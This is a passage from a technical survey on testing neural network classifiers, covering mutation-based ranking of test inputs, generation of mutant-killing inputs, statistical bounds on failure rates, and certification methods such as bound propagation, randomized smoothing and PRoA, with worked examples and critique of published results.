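1. Make a set of mutants of the model and several altered copies of each input.
2. Run the original input through the mutants, and the altered copies through the original model.
3. Turn the changes in the outputs into features, a list of numbers that describes the input.
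4. Train a ranking model on inputs that people have already labelled, so that it learns which features go with wrong answers.
5. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how likely they are to be failures, and label them from the top.

The fourth step matters because the two kinds of change can rank photographs differently. Suppose 40 of 100 mutants change the label of one photograph, but only 2 of its 20 altered copies do. For another photograph, 10 mutants and 12 altered copies change the label. These counts alone do not show which photograph is more likely to be a failure. The ranking model learns from past failures how much weight to give each kind of change.

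In *Test input prioritization for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Dang, Li and colleagues mention adding noise to weights and altering layers as examples of PRIMA's model mutations. They also note that PRIMA can rank inputs for models that predict numbers, which have no class scores to compare.

Researchers usually grade a ranking by its average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which is high when failures come early:

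APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) ÷ (number of failures × number of inputs) + 1 ÷ (2 × number of inputs)

If a list of ten inputs has failures in first and third place, its APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 0.85. With the failures in fifth and ninth place, it is 0.35. A random order averages 0.5, and the best possible order of these ten inputs scores 0.9.

### What the extra computation buys

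Ranking by confidence takes much less computation because it runs the original model only once on each input. It puts the inputs with the least decisive answers first, for example those with the smallest margins. In *CertPri*, Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023) object that PRIMA does only 10% better than confidence-based methods on average but takes more than 100 times as long.

Whether PRIMA is worth its longer running time depends on how much effort labeling takes. Suppose ranking by confidence takes one minute, and a specialist who labels the first 1,000 inputs finds 200 failures. PRIMA would take over 100 minutes and, if its 10% improvement applied to this count, would lead the specialist to 220 failures in the same number of inputs. Finding 20 more failures without PRIMA would take at least 100 more labels, since failures get rarer further down the list. At two minutes per label, that would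 take the specialist over three hours. Confidence is the better choice when labeling takes little effort or when a system has to rank inputs as they arrive.

Faster ways to run mutants narrow the gap only a little. Ghanbari and colleagues used memoization to save about 45% of the computation on average. Even if that saving applied to all of PRIMA's extra work, it would reduce a factor of 100 to about 55.

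Zheng and colleagues also object that the ranking model needs labelled examples, so its quality depends on how many there are and how evenly they cover the classes. They add that an attacker who knows the mutation operators could design misclassified inputs whose labels don't change under mutation, which would put those inputs at the bottom of the list. This second objection also applies to confidence-based methods, because an attacker can make a model confident in a wrong answer. In PRIMA's favour, Zheng and colleagues cite a finding that confidence-based methods do about 30% worse on sequential data such as text.

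They also had a rival to propose. CertPri ranks an input by how much it would have to change for the classifier to become more confident in the answer it already gives. For a confidence of c, the target is

target = c × [1 + log(1 + c)], up to a maximum of 1

An image that the classifier labels with a confidence of 0.6 therefore has a target of about 0.88. Zheng and colleagues estimate the smallest change that could reach the target and put the inputs with the lowest estimates first. They found that correctly classified inputs needed larger changes than misclassified ones. They explain that a misclassified image often mixes features of several classes, so a small change is enough to strengthen one of them.

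CertPri ranked inputs 53.97% better than its competitors on average, but those competitors include both strong and weak methods, so the figure does not show by how much CertPri beats PRIMA. The guarantee in its name concerns the size of the change needed to reach the target, so an input near the top of the list is not guaranteed to be a failure.

### Whether a ranking needs both kinds of mutation

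PRIMA's lead over confidence could come from the mutants, the altered inputs or simply learning on past failures. Later tools, all from the University of Luxembourg, help to separate these explanations. Two of them rank inputs for graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as bank accounts connected by transfers. *GraphPrior* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2023) mutates only the model. *Test Input Prioritization for Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) presents NodeRank, which also mutates the inputs by inserting links between items or changing their attributes. The third tool, MLPrior, is for older kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, that work on tables of data.

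| Tool | What it mutates | Pairs of model and dataset | Average improvement in APFD over other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPrior | Model | 604 | 4.76% to 49.60% |
| NodeRank | Model and inputs | 124 | 4.41% to 58.11% |
| MLPrior | Model and inputs | 185 | 14.74% to 66.93% |

These figures are for ordinary inputs. The ranges are not comparable because the tools were tested against different methods on different data. The high ends also make the tools look better than they are. Over all its experiments, MLPrior had an average APFD of 0.827, which is 66% better than random order (0.499) but only 16% better than confidence (0.711).

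NodeRank provides the most direct evidence that mutants help. Li, Dang and colleagues compared the tool with and without model mutations and found that the mutants helped even though it already had the results for altered inputs. They used DeepCrime's statistical rule for kills in this comparison, so chance is a less likely explanation. However, NodeRank makes its mutants by changing training settings, so this benefit requires retraining.

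For MLPrior, Dang and colleagues measured the importance of features instead of removing any. Their ranking model uses many small decision trees. For each of 25 combinations of classifier and dataset, they listed the ten features that did most to divide the data in those trees. For a logistic regression model that predicts people's incomes, five of the ten features came from mutants, four from altered inputs and one from the person's original attributes. All three sources appear in 23 of the 25 lists. The other two lists, both for a classifier called XGBoost, contain no features from mutants.

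A feature's importance to the ranking model is weaker evidence of its value than the effect of removing it. If mutants and altered inputs both reveal a small margin, the model may use some features of each even if either kind alone would be enough. Dang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that much of MLPrior's performance comes from the learning itself. When they gave the same features to four weaker ranking models, average APFD fell to between 0.683 and 0.770, and two of the four did worse than ranking by confidence. MLPrior's ranking model also uses each input's original attributes, which confidence-based methods don't use. A fairer comparison would be with a trained ranking model that uses the attributes and the confidence but no mutations.

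*Mutation-Based Deep Learning Framework Testing Method in JavaScript Environment* (2024) reports a cleaner experiment on a different problem, how to find bugs in the software libraries that run neural networks. Its tool gives these libraries mutated models and mutated inputs, and the experiment switched off each kind of mutation in turn. Mutating only the models exposed more crashes and wrong results than mutating neither, and mutating the inputs as well exposed more still. However, these faults were in library code, and an unusual model can trigger a library bug without revealing anything about which photographs a trained classifier gets wrong.

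### Ranking attacked inputs with a stand-in model

Testers cannot mutate a model if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. For such cases, Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, train a small stand-in network to copy the model's outputs. They repeatedly alter the training images, find those that the two networks label differently, and add them to the stand-in's training data with the original model's labels. They then mutate the stand-in and rank adversarial inputs by how easily the mutations change the inputs' labels, using the same kind of sequential test as Wang and colleagues.

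They tried this with two target network designs, two image collections (handwritten digits and clothing), two attacks and three mutation operators, for 24 comparisons in total. A fourth operator, weight shuffling, was useless because its mutants behaved almost exactly like the stand-in. In each comparison, they counted the failures in the selected inputs and divided by the maximum possible for a selection of that size.

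Rahman and Eisty's method had the highest rate in 12 of the 24 comparisons, and random selection beat it in eight. These published figures don't support their conclusion that the method consistently beats the alternatives. The table also contains at least some errors, because two of the rates for other methods are above 1, which is impossible by definition.

The random results also suggest that the method selected most of the inputs. In the first comparison, a random selection found 87% of the failures, which would be expected only if it included roughly 87% of all the inputs. If the tester still has to run that many inputs, the ranking doesn't save much work.

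The order of the selected inputs was no better than random, with an APFD between 0.494 and 0.505 in every comparison. The benefit to testers is also unclear. They already know the correct label of an attacked image because they made it from a labelled one, so the ranking saves only runs of the target. The method may run dozens of small mutants to avoid one run of the target, which makes sense only if the target is very large or its owner charges for each answer.

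### Creating inputs that kill surviving mutants

Selection fails if no available input exposes a mutant. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, describe a tool that creates new inputs for this purpose. It starts with a DeepCrime mutant that the current test set does not kill, then searches as follows:

1. Train several copies of the mutant and at least one of the original.
2. Take a varied group of training inputs that the original handles correctly, and make a small random change to each.
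3. Run the changed inputs through all the copies and score them.
4. Save an input if an original copy gets it right and at least one mutant copy gets it wrong. If a saved input came from the same starting image, keep only the better of the two.
5. Change the best inputs again, replace the worst with fresh ones, and go back to step 3.

For handwritten digits, the search ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 digits at a time. DeepMetis converts a digit into smooth curves, moves one of the points that define them, and redraws the digit, which is more likely to produce a plausible pen stroke than altering pixels directly. The other test case was a network that estimates where a person is looking from a picture of one eye. For this network, DeepMetis changes the settings of a program that draws eyes, such as the angle of the head or the lighting, and the program supplies the correct answer.

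Two scores guide the search. The first measures how close an input is to fooling the mutant, added up over its copies:

score = Σ over mutant copies (confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class)

The first score adds −1 for each mutated copy that gets the input wrong and, for each copy that gets it right, the margin by which it does so. Lower totals are better. If a digit fools two of five copies and the other three get it right by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its score is −1 − 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or −1.4. A digit that fools one copy and that the other four get right by only 0.1 each scores −0.6, so the search favours the first digit. For the gaze network, an answer counts as wrong if it is more than 5° off, and the score adds up how far each copy is from that limit. The second score is an input's distance from the nearest saved input, which stops the search from producing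 many near-identical inputs.

To find out how many mutant copies the search needs, Riccio and colleagues compared four settings over 12 digit mutants and 10 gaze mutants. The percentages are average mutation scores after adding the new inputs, with each mutant that has no adjustable strength counting as either 0% or 100%:

| Mutant copies in the search | Digits | Gaze | Search time for one digit mutant |
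|---|---|---|---|
| None (before adding inputs) | 2% | 29% | |
| 1 | 86% | 40% | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 89% | 68% | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 89% | 68% | 47 minutes |
| 20 | 87% | 63% | 57 minutes |

Five copies were enough. Using five instead of one made little difference for digits but worked much better for gaze. The main result, an average improvement of 63%, is the mean of the gains with five copies, which were 87 percentage points for digits and 39 for gaze.

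Those gains are large partly because Riccio and colleagues weakened the test sets first. The full sets already had mutation scores of 100% for digits and 92.5% for gaze, which left little to improve. For the digits, they kept only the 4,813 test images on which the classifier was completely confident. Many of the mutants were also drastic. One was trained with about 90% of the data deleted, a fault the full test set would have caught.

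A tester with plenty of unlabelled digits may therefore not need DeepMetis. Riccio and colleagues removed the images that the network classified with lower confidence, and the full set, with those images included, killed every mutant. Labelling the images in a large pool that the network is least confident about would probably have done the same. Creating inputs makes more sense when the pool is small or contains few difficult cases.

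### How much the mutants guide the search

DeepJanus, another tool, changes digits and eyes in the same way as DeepMetis, but it looks for inputs close to the original model's mistakes and doesn't use mutants. It reached 61% on digits and 33% on gaze, compared with 89% and 68% for DeepMetis. Guidance from mutants probably explains part of that difference, but DeepMetis also produced more inputs, with an average of 19 digits per mutant instead of 8, and 517 eyes instead of 76. Adding equal numbers from each tool would have been a fairer test.

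DLFuzz, which adds pixel noise, did almost as well as DeepMetis on digits. It reached 85%, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the 12 mutants. But it needed 91 new digits per mutant, so the main benefit of DeepMetis in this comparison was that people would have fewer new digits to label.

New inputs that kill only the mutant they were made for would be of little use, since testers want to catch faults they don't yet know about. Riccio and colleagues therefore tested whether the inputs also kill other mutants. For each mutant, they added to the test set only the inputs created for mutants from other mutation operators, then checked whether the enlarged set killed that mutant. It did so in 82% of runs (90% for digits and 71% for gaze). Two of the 23 mutants were killed in only one run out of ten. One was a digit classifier with different starting weights, and the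 other was a gaze network trained with 46% of its data deleted.

This is good evidence that the new inputs are not specific to one operator, but weaker evidence that mutants are the best guide for choosing inputs, because there was no control with the same number of ordinary images. For gaze, the enlarged test set added about 4,600 images to the original 4,000, and even randomly chosen images might have killed some of the mutants.

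*Improving Testing of Deep-Learning Systems* (Deokuliar, Sangwan and colleagues, 2024) combines mutation testing with differential testing, which looks for inputs on which separately built networks disagree. If one network classifies an input as a 4 and another classifies it as a 9, at least one is wrong, so testers can find errors without first labelling the input. The procedure for handwritten digits uses DeepMutation to score the test set and DeepXplore, a differential testing tool, to create more inputs to raise the score. The mutants show gaps in the test set, but they do not guide the search for new inputs as they do in DeepMetis.

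Deokuliar and colleagues conclude that the combination gives better test data. A higher mutation score alone would be weak support for this, because adding inputs can't lower DeepMutation's class-based score when the set of mutants is fixed. Any class already killed by one input remains killed when others are added. To show that disagreement between networks is a good way to choose inputs, they would need to add the same number of randomly chosen digits to the original test set and compare the scores.

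### How selected inputs can mislead

An input that kills many mutants may have no clear right answer. Rahman and Eisty warn that attacked images near a decision boundary can be hard even for people to classify, and a search for mutant-killing inputs moves towards that boundary. Suppose DeepMetis alters a 3 until the original network classifies it as a 3 and all five mutant copies classify it as an 8. If half of the people shown the image also see an 8, the mutants are not clearly wrong. Drawing digits with smooth curves makes nonsense images less likely, but it can still turn one digit into another. Riccio and colleagues counted kills and did not ask people to classify the new digits. Created inputs need the same check that strong augmentations need, in which two people label them blind.

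Even clear inputs can misrepresent a model's accuracy if a tester selects them for being difficult. Suppose a classifier has 95% accuracy, getting 500 of 10,000 images wrong. A good ranking might put 300 of those errors among the first 500 images. The classifier's accuracy on these 500 would be 40%, which reflects how well the ranking finds errors. Dang and colleagues treat finding failures and estimating accuracy as separate tasks, and describe other methods for estimating accuracy, such as choosing a subset whose distribution closely matches that of the full set.

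A tester can do both tasks with one set of labels by drawing some of them at random from each part of the ranking. Here is an example for the same 10,000 images:

| Part of the ranking | Images | Labelled at random | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 160 | 160 × 2 = 320 |
| Remainder | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 9 × 20 = 180 |

The estimated total is 500 errors, which gives the correct accuracy of 95%. Dividing the 169 errors found by the 950 labels would have given 82%. The nine errors in the lower part also matter because they were ranked as unlikely failures, so a tester who labels only from the top would never see them.

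The top-ranked inputs can also expose the same failure repeatedly. Rahman and Eisty measured variety by counting the distinct pairs of true and predicted class among the failures, such as a 7 misclassified as a 1. With ten classes, there are 90 possible pairs. Two methods that favour inputs unlike the training data found the fewest failures overall but generally the widest variety. An engineer who wants to know what kinds of mistake a network makes may prefer 50 different failures to 200 cases of a 7 misclassified as a 1.

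### Checking what each half adds

To find out whether a ranking needs mutants, altered inputs or both, a tester can remove each in turn and count failures that played no part in building the ranking:

1. Collect labelled inputs, including failures, and split them into a training part and a held-out part. Keep near-duplicates, such as frames from the same video, in the same part.
2. Record each input's margin, the share of mutants that change its label and the share of altered copies that do.
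3. Train the same kind of ranking model on four sets of features: the margin alone, the margin with altered copies, the margin with mutants, and all three.
4. Rank the held-out inputs with each model. Count the failures among the first 500, or however many the project can afford to label.
5. Repeat the procedure with new mutants and new altered copies to see how much the counts vary.

Suppose the held-out part has 10,000 inputs and 400 failures, and the results are:

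| Features | Failures in the first 500 |
|---|---|
| Margin | 210 |
| Margin and altered copies | 236 |
| Margin and mutants | 232 |
| All three | 240 |

In this example, mutants and altered copies mostly reveal the same failures. Compared with ranking by the margin alone, adding mutants finds 22 more failures and adding altered copies finds 26 more. Adding both finds 30 more, which is only four more than with altered copies and eight more than with mutants. A tester should therefore pick whichever kind requires fewer resources here, which will often be altered copies.

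A difference of four may also be due to chance. Suppose the ranking with all three finds 15 failures that the ranking without mutants misses, and the ranking without mutants finds 11 that the first misses. If the two rankings were equally good, each of those 26 failures would be equally likely to be found by either one, and a gap of four or more would be common.

The rankings should also use equal computing time. If the full ranking uses 100 mutants and 100 altered copies, a ranking based on only one of these should use 200. Otherwise, the full ranking may do better only because it has more samples.

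The hardest version of this check leaves a whole type of failure out of the training data. A tester might train the ranking models on failures in rain and fog, then count how many night-time failures each one finds. This would show whether a ranking model has learned general signs of failure or only what past failures looked like.

The same approach works for created inputs. A tester can make four enlarged versions of one test set by adding 100 images to each: random ordinary images, ordinary images with the smallest margins, altered copies chosen without mutants, or inputs created by a search like DeepMetis. The tester then counts how many unfamiliar faults each version detects. Riccio and colleagues used mutants as the unfamiliar faults because they knew of no public collection of reproducible real ones in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues have since worked with 86 real faults that have known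 fixes, so a tester could now run each version on the faulty and corrected programs and count the real faults it exposes.

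## What the results can certify

Suppose an engineer alters each of 100 photographs in 30 ways, runs the 3,000 copies through a classifier and finds no errors. Depending on how the engineer chose the photographs and alterations, this result could support a statistical bound on the failure rate, or it could show only that the classifier was correct on those 3,000 copies.

### Failures and finite lists

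Failures are the easiest results to interpret. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) defines a robustness claim as covering every input within a set distance of a correctly classified one, so a single misclassified input in that region disproves the claim. The paper's tool ignores samples that also lie close to an image with a different label, because the right answer there is uncertain. It samples only the edge of each region, where errors are more likely, so the number of failures it finds can't be read as a failure rate for the whole region. Similarly, killing a post-training mutant proves that the test set exposes that mutant, but proves nothing about other mutants.

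Passing a set of tests certifies a network only on the cases tested. A network that reads a digit correctly when it is rotated by 1°, 2° and 3° may still misread it at 2.5°. Testing leaves no such gaps when it covers every possible case. For example, if a company will ship only one 8-bit version of a network, running that version on the test images shows exactly how it handles those images.

### What random trials add

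Random sampling allows a tester to say something about changes that nobody tried. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is about 5%, and with any higher rate it is smaller still. So after 3,000 passes, 0.1% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, when there are no failures,

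95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The bound is still useful if a few trials fail. One failure in 3,000 trials raises it to about 0.16%, and five raise it to about 0.35%.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose each trial used a random angle within 5° of upright, with every angle equally likely, but the real camera spends half its time between 4.5° and 5° off. Only a tenth of the test rotations were in that range, so the failure rate in use could be as high as 0.5%, five times the bound. For a camera tilted by 6°, the test gives no bound.

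### Thirty copies of one photograph

Copies of the same photograph tend to pass or fail together, so the engineer's 3,000 results are not 3,000 independent trials. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern with rotated images.

In an extreme case, a classifier fails on every altered copy of 2% of photographs and on no copies of the rest, so its failure rate is 2%. The chance that 100 random photographs include none of the ones it fails on is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The engineer would then see 3,000 passes and report a failure rate below 0.1%, when the real rate is 20 times that.

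The safe approach is to count photographs rather than altered copies. If the 100 photographs are a random sample and none fails on any of its 30 copies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. More copies of the same photographs give more information about those photographs but do not lower this bound. To lower it to 0.1%, the engineer needs about 3,000 different photographs, and one random alteration of each is enough.

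When there are some failures, testers can estimate how much the copies overlap:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (copies per photograph − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between results for copies of the same photograph. If ρ is 0.3, the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 309 independent trials. If there are no failures, ρ cannot be estimated from the data, so the engineer should assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count the results as 100 independent trials.

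Whether trials are independent also depends on the claim. Three thousand random rotations of one photograph are independent trials for a claim about that photograph, and they support a bound of 0.1% for it.

In a crossed design, every mutant is tested on the same inputs, so both mutants and inputs repeat across trials. If 50 random mutants each classify the same 60 altered photographs correctly, there are again 3,000 passes, but at most 50 of them can be chosen without repeating a mutant or a photograph. The upper bound on the failure rate for new mutants on new photographs is therefore about 6%. A tester can avoid this repetition by drawing a new photograph, mutant and alteration for every trial, which is practical for mutants that need no retraining.

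### Estimating a failure rate

Estimating a rate takes many more trials than showing that it is low. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of trials that is sufficient whatever the true rate is:

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, the number of trials n is ln(40) ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,445. An error of at most half a point takes four times as many trials, about 73,800.

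Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) point out in *PRoA* that the tester must also choose n in advance. Someone who checks the results after every trial and stops when they look good will get a misleading estimate more than 5% of the time. Their assessment tool, PRoA, uses a version of the inequality that remains valid whenever the tester stops, but it requires a larger sample. By their formula, a tester who continues until the error bound falls to one point at 95% confidence needs about 63,000 trials.

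Repairing the network has a similar effect to stopping early. If an engineer retrains a classifier on the images it got wrong and then tests it on the same images, the new passes are not a random sample, so the repaired network has to be tested on a new random sample.

### What a mutation score bounds

Suppose a test set kills 95 of 100 mutants made by adding random noise to a network's weights. If the mutants are a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that the test set would kill at least about 90% of all mutants made by that operator at that noise strength. This result does not estimate the share of real faults the test set would detect, because the mutants are not a sample of real faults.

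Mutation testing could bound the share of real faults that a test set misses only if the mutants came from a population known to represent real faults. Ahmed and Makedonski's low realism scores suggest that current operators do not provide one. Testing on real faults avoids this problem, but a bound would still require a random sample of them. If the 86 reproducible faults in Ahmed and colleagues' study were such a sample, a test set that exposed all of them would miss at most about 3.4% of faults, with 95% confidence. But these are the faults that researchers managed to find and reproduce, so they are probably easier to detect than most. A high correlation between mutation scores and faults found, as in TEASMA, can make the score a useful guide, but it does not establish a bound.

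Mutants support stronger conclusions when the tester is evaluating the network. If 200 random noise mutants all give the same answer for an image, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.5% of such mutants would change the answer. This is a valid statistical certificate for a specified distribution of weight changes. For pre-training mutants, each training run counts as one independent sample, so 20 retrained networks without a failure give a bound of only 14%.

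### Attacks and unlisted changes

A low failure rate offers little protection against someone who is looking for failures. If 0.05% of rotations fool a network, random rotations will rarely reveal the problem, but an attacker needs to find only one that works.

Experiments with PRoA show how large this gap can be. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 76.8% accurate on images rotated at random by up to 35° in either direction. Its accuracy fell to 26.9% when an image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right at every angle in a grid search.

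Mutation testing and augmentation testing also give no bound for types of change the tester did not try. If the tester tried only blur and rotation, for example, more trials with blur will not provide a bound for fog. A tester who needs to cover every change in a range, including the worst one, needs a proof.

### Three ways to get a certificate

Three kinds of method certify a classifier against changes such as rotation. They differ in what they need and what they prove.

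| Method | What the tester needs | What a certificate proves about one image |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | The network's weights and an exact formula for the change | No change in the stated range alters the network's answer |
| Transformation-specific smoothing | Many runs on randomly altered copies, both in testing and in use | With a stated confidence, no change in the stated range alters the majority vote |
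| Probabilistic assessment | Many runs on randomly altered copies, in testing only | With a stated confidence, the answer changes for less than a stated share of random alterations |

Tsai and colleagues' joint bounds extend the first kind of certificate to simultaneous changes in inputs and weights, but they are very loose.

### Proofs for rotations and camera movements

Rotating an image moves every pixel along a curve, so a proof has to cover infinitely many images. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a tool called Super-DeepG that does this in four steps:

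1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles. For each pixel, fit one straight line just below the sampled brightness values and another just above them.
2. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between each line and the true brightness can change with the angle.
3. Use that limit to move the lines outwards until they enclose the true brightness at every angle, including those between the samples.
4. Push these bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no rotation in the range can cause an error.

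The third step makes this a proof rather than a list of tests. Suppose the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the tool checks the middle of each of 250 equal slices of a 1° range. Every angle is then within 0.002° of a checked one, so moving the line by 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001 covers the angles in between.

Cohen and colleagues tested networks on 100 images from each of three collections:

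| Images | Rotation | Images with a proof | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Up to 30° either way | 98% | 0.4 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 10° either way | 65% | 1.9 seconds |
| TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) | Up to 5° either way | 18% | 3.7 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, the network classified only 74% of the unrotated images correctly, so 65% is close to the maximum. An older tool, DeepG, took about 40 minutes per image to reach the same result.

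The share of images with a proof also depends on how finely the tool divides the range. When Super-DeepG split the 60° range for digits into pieces of 6°, it proved 86% of the images robust. With pieces of 1°, it proved 98%, because the smaller pieces gave tighter bounds for the same network and rotations. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call such methods "sound but incomplete", meaning that whatever they prove is true, but they fail to prove some true things. So if a tool proves a digit safe up to 2° and a tester finds an error at 4°, the results show only that the network's true limit is somewhere between the two.

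Real cameras also move in three dimensions. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of proof to changes in a camera's position and angle. The proofs assume an ideal pinhole camera with known lens distortion and a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing blocking the view. If the camera turns without changing position, the scene does not have to be flat.

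The share of images that can be verified falls quickly as the camera movement gets larger. When the camera turned sideways, verification succeeded for 76% of digits for angles up to 1°, 25% up to 5° and none up to 10°. For a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible, it succeeded for 16% of images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°. It succeeded for no traffic signs for turns of up to 5° or movements of up to a metre, though 178 of those attempts ran out of time.

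Certificates also depend on small details of image processing, so a certificate for one way of filling the gaps at the edge of a rotated image does not carry over to another. For rotations of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues verified 34% of CIFAR-10 images with black pixels filling the gaps and 42% with copies of the edge pixels.

The networks in such studies are also still small. Das and colleagues, for example, used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons each to study how verifiers can reuse parts of earlier proofs. Their method for deciding when to reuse them was, on average, only 1.13 times as fast as the previous method.

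### Certifying a vote over altered copies

Smoothing works with larger networks because it never looks inside them. Instead, it certifies a new classifier built around the network. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, introduced a version for specific transformations. For brightness, it works roughly as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, each with a random brightness change from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
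2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common class as the answer.
3. Calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the vote.
4. If p is above one half, no brightness change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

This is because brightening the original image only shifts the bell curve. If the shift is small, the old and new curves overlap heavily, so most of the votes must stay the same. With σ at 0.1 of the brightness range and p at 0.9, no change smaller than about 0.13 of the range can alter the outcome of the vote.

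Rotation is harder because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels again, so rotating an image by 10° and then by 5° does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by 15°. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this blending error and allow for it. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for every rotation of up to 30° in either direction.

That guarantee applies only to the vote, so a company that certifies the vote and then ships the network alone cannot rely on it. The number of copies also limits how large a change the tester can certify. With 100 copies that all agree, p is only about 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, and the largest certifiable change is 1.5σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ, so 100 times the computation only slightly more than doubles the largest certifiable change.

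*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports experiments at the larger scale, with 10,000 noisy copies of each of 500 ImageNet images, or five million runs. The experiments allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each image separately. If every image received a certificate with that chance of being wrong, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 certificates was wrong.

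In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) object that transformation-specific certificates cover only changes that someone listed in advance. Their method finds the 500 training images most similar to the test image, measures how those images differ from each other, and adds noise in the same directions. For a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of faces, they certified 92% of images at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary noise at the same setting.

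The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods. The new certificates also cover at most 500 directions of change, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. They hold only if the noise pattern stays fixed when the image changes, so a system that computed a new pattern for each photograph would lose the guarantee. Niazi and colleagues tested 100 images, so the 92% has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 96%.

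### Certifying that failures are rare

PRoA certifies the network itself but allows some failures. For each image, the tester chooses a range of alterations, a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level. The tool draws random alterations until it can determine whether the failure rate is below the tolerated one or it reaches a sample limit.

PRoA counts an altered copy of an image as a pass only if every class's probability changes by less than half the original gap between the top two classes, which guarantees that the answer stays the same. Suppose the network gives its top class a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, so half the gap is 0.25. A copy with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.30 keeps the same answer but counts as a failure, because the top probability fell by 0.26. Some robust images will therefore not be certified.

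PRoA certified 32.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for the same classifier and rotations as in the grid search, with a tolerance of 5% and 99.99% confidence. This is much closer to the grid-search accuracy (26.9%) than to the accuracy on random rotations (76.8%), so the classifier must fail on more than 5% of rotations for many images.

PRoA also works on large networks. For one ImageNet classifier, ResNetV2-50, it certified 57.8% of 500 images for rotation at the same tolerance and confidence. But being able to stop at any time requires many more altered copies of each image. By its formula, PRoA needs about 3,800 copies to certify an image at these settings, even if every copy passes. A tester who fixed the sample size in advance would need only 180 passes for the same claim.

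### Bounding the error under random noise

When a network predicts a number, such as a price or a death rate, a tester may care more about the size of the error than about whether the answer changed. Levene and Harris (2026) propose a measure for this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. They add random noise to the inputs of a whole test set, calculate the mean squared error, and repeat this many times. Their robustness value θ is the level that the error stays below in 95% of the repeats, so a lower θ is better.

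They tried this on five small networks. For a network that reads digits, tested on 1,000 images, θ reached twice the clean-image error when the noise on each pixel had a standard deviation of about 15% of that pixel's normal variation. For a network that detects breast cancer from cell measurements, θ reached twice the clean error at about 30%.

The 95% refers to repeats of the noise on one test set, so θ does not cover new inputs or the worst possible noise. The error is also averaged over inputs, so one patient's prediction could be badly wrong in every repeat without raising θ much. A simulated value of θ is an estimate. For an upper bound, a tester can take the largest error in 59 independent repeats, which is at least as high as the real θ with 95% confidence (the chance that all 59 errors fall below θ is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05).

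Levene and Harris also combine their results into an overall index, which is misleading because it rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1 and so removes the size of the error. The index ranks a network that predicts cancer death rates as the most robust of the five, even though that network's θ doubled at about 5% noise, the lowest level among the five, and reached more than 90 times the clean error on their fitted curve at the highest noise level.

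### A certified answer can be wrong

As with local robustness, a certified answer can be stable but wrong. *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would earn a certificate for every image but be useless. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only the certified images that the classifier also gets right, which they can do only because the test images have labels.

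In deployment, nobody knows an image's correct label, and the system can certify a wrong answer if an attacker altered the image before it arrived. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to look for errors, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also warn that the usual certificates, which cover only pixel changes up to a certain size, are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. A rotation of a few degrees can change many pixels by a large amount.

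### Where the combined test fits in ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series of documents on this subject. The first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), sorts methods into three groups:

| Group | Basis | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measurements on specified data | Does performance reach the target, and how does it change with conditions? |
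| Formal | Mathematical proof | Does the property hold everywhere in the stated domain? |
| Empirical | Experiments, observation and expert judgement | Did the system behave acceptably in the scenarios tried? |

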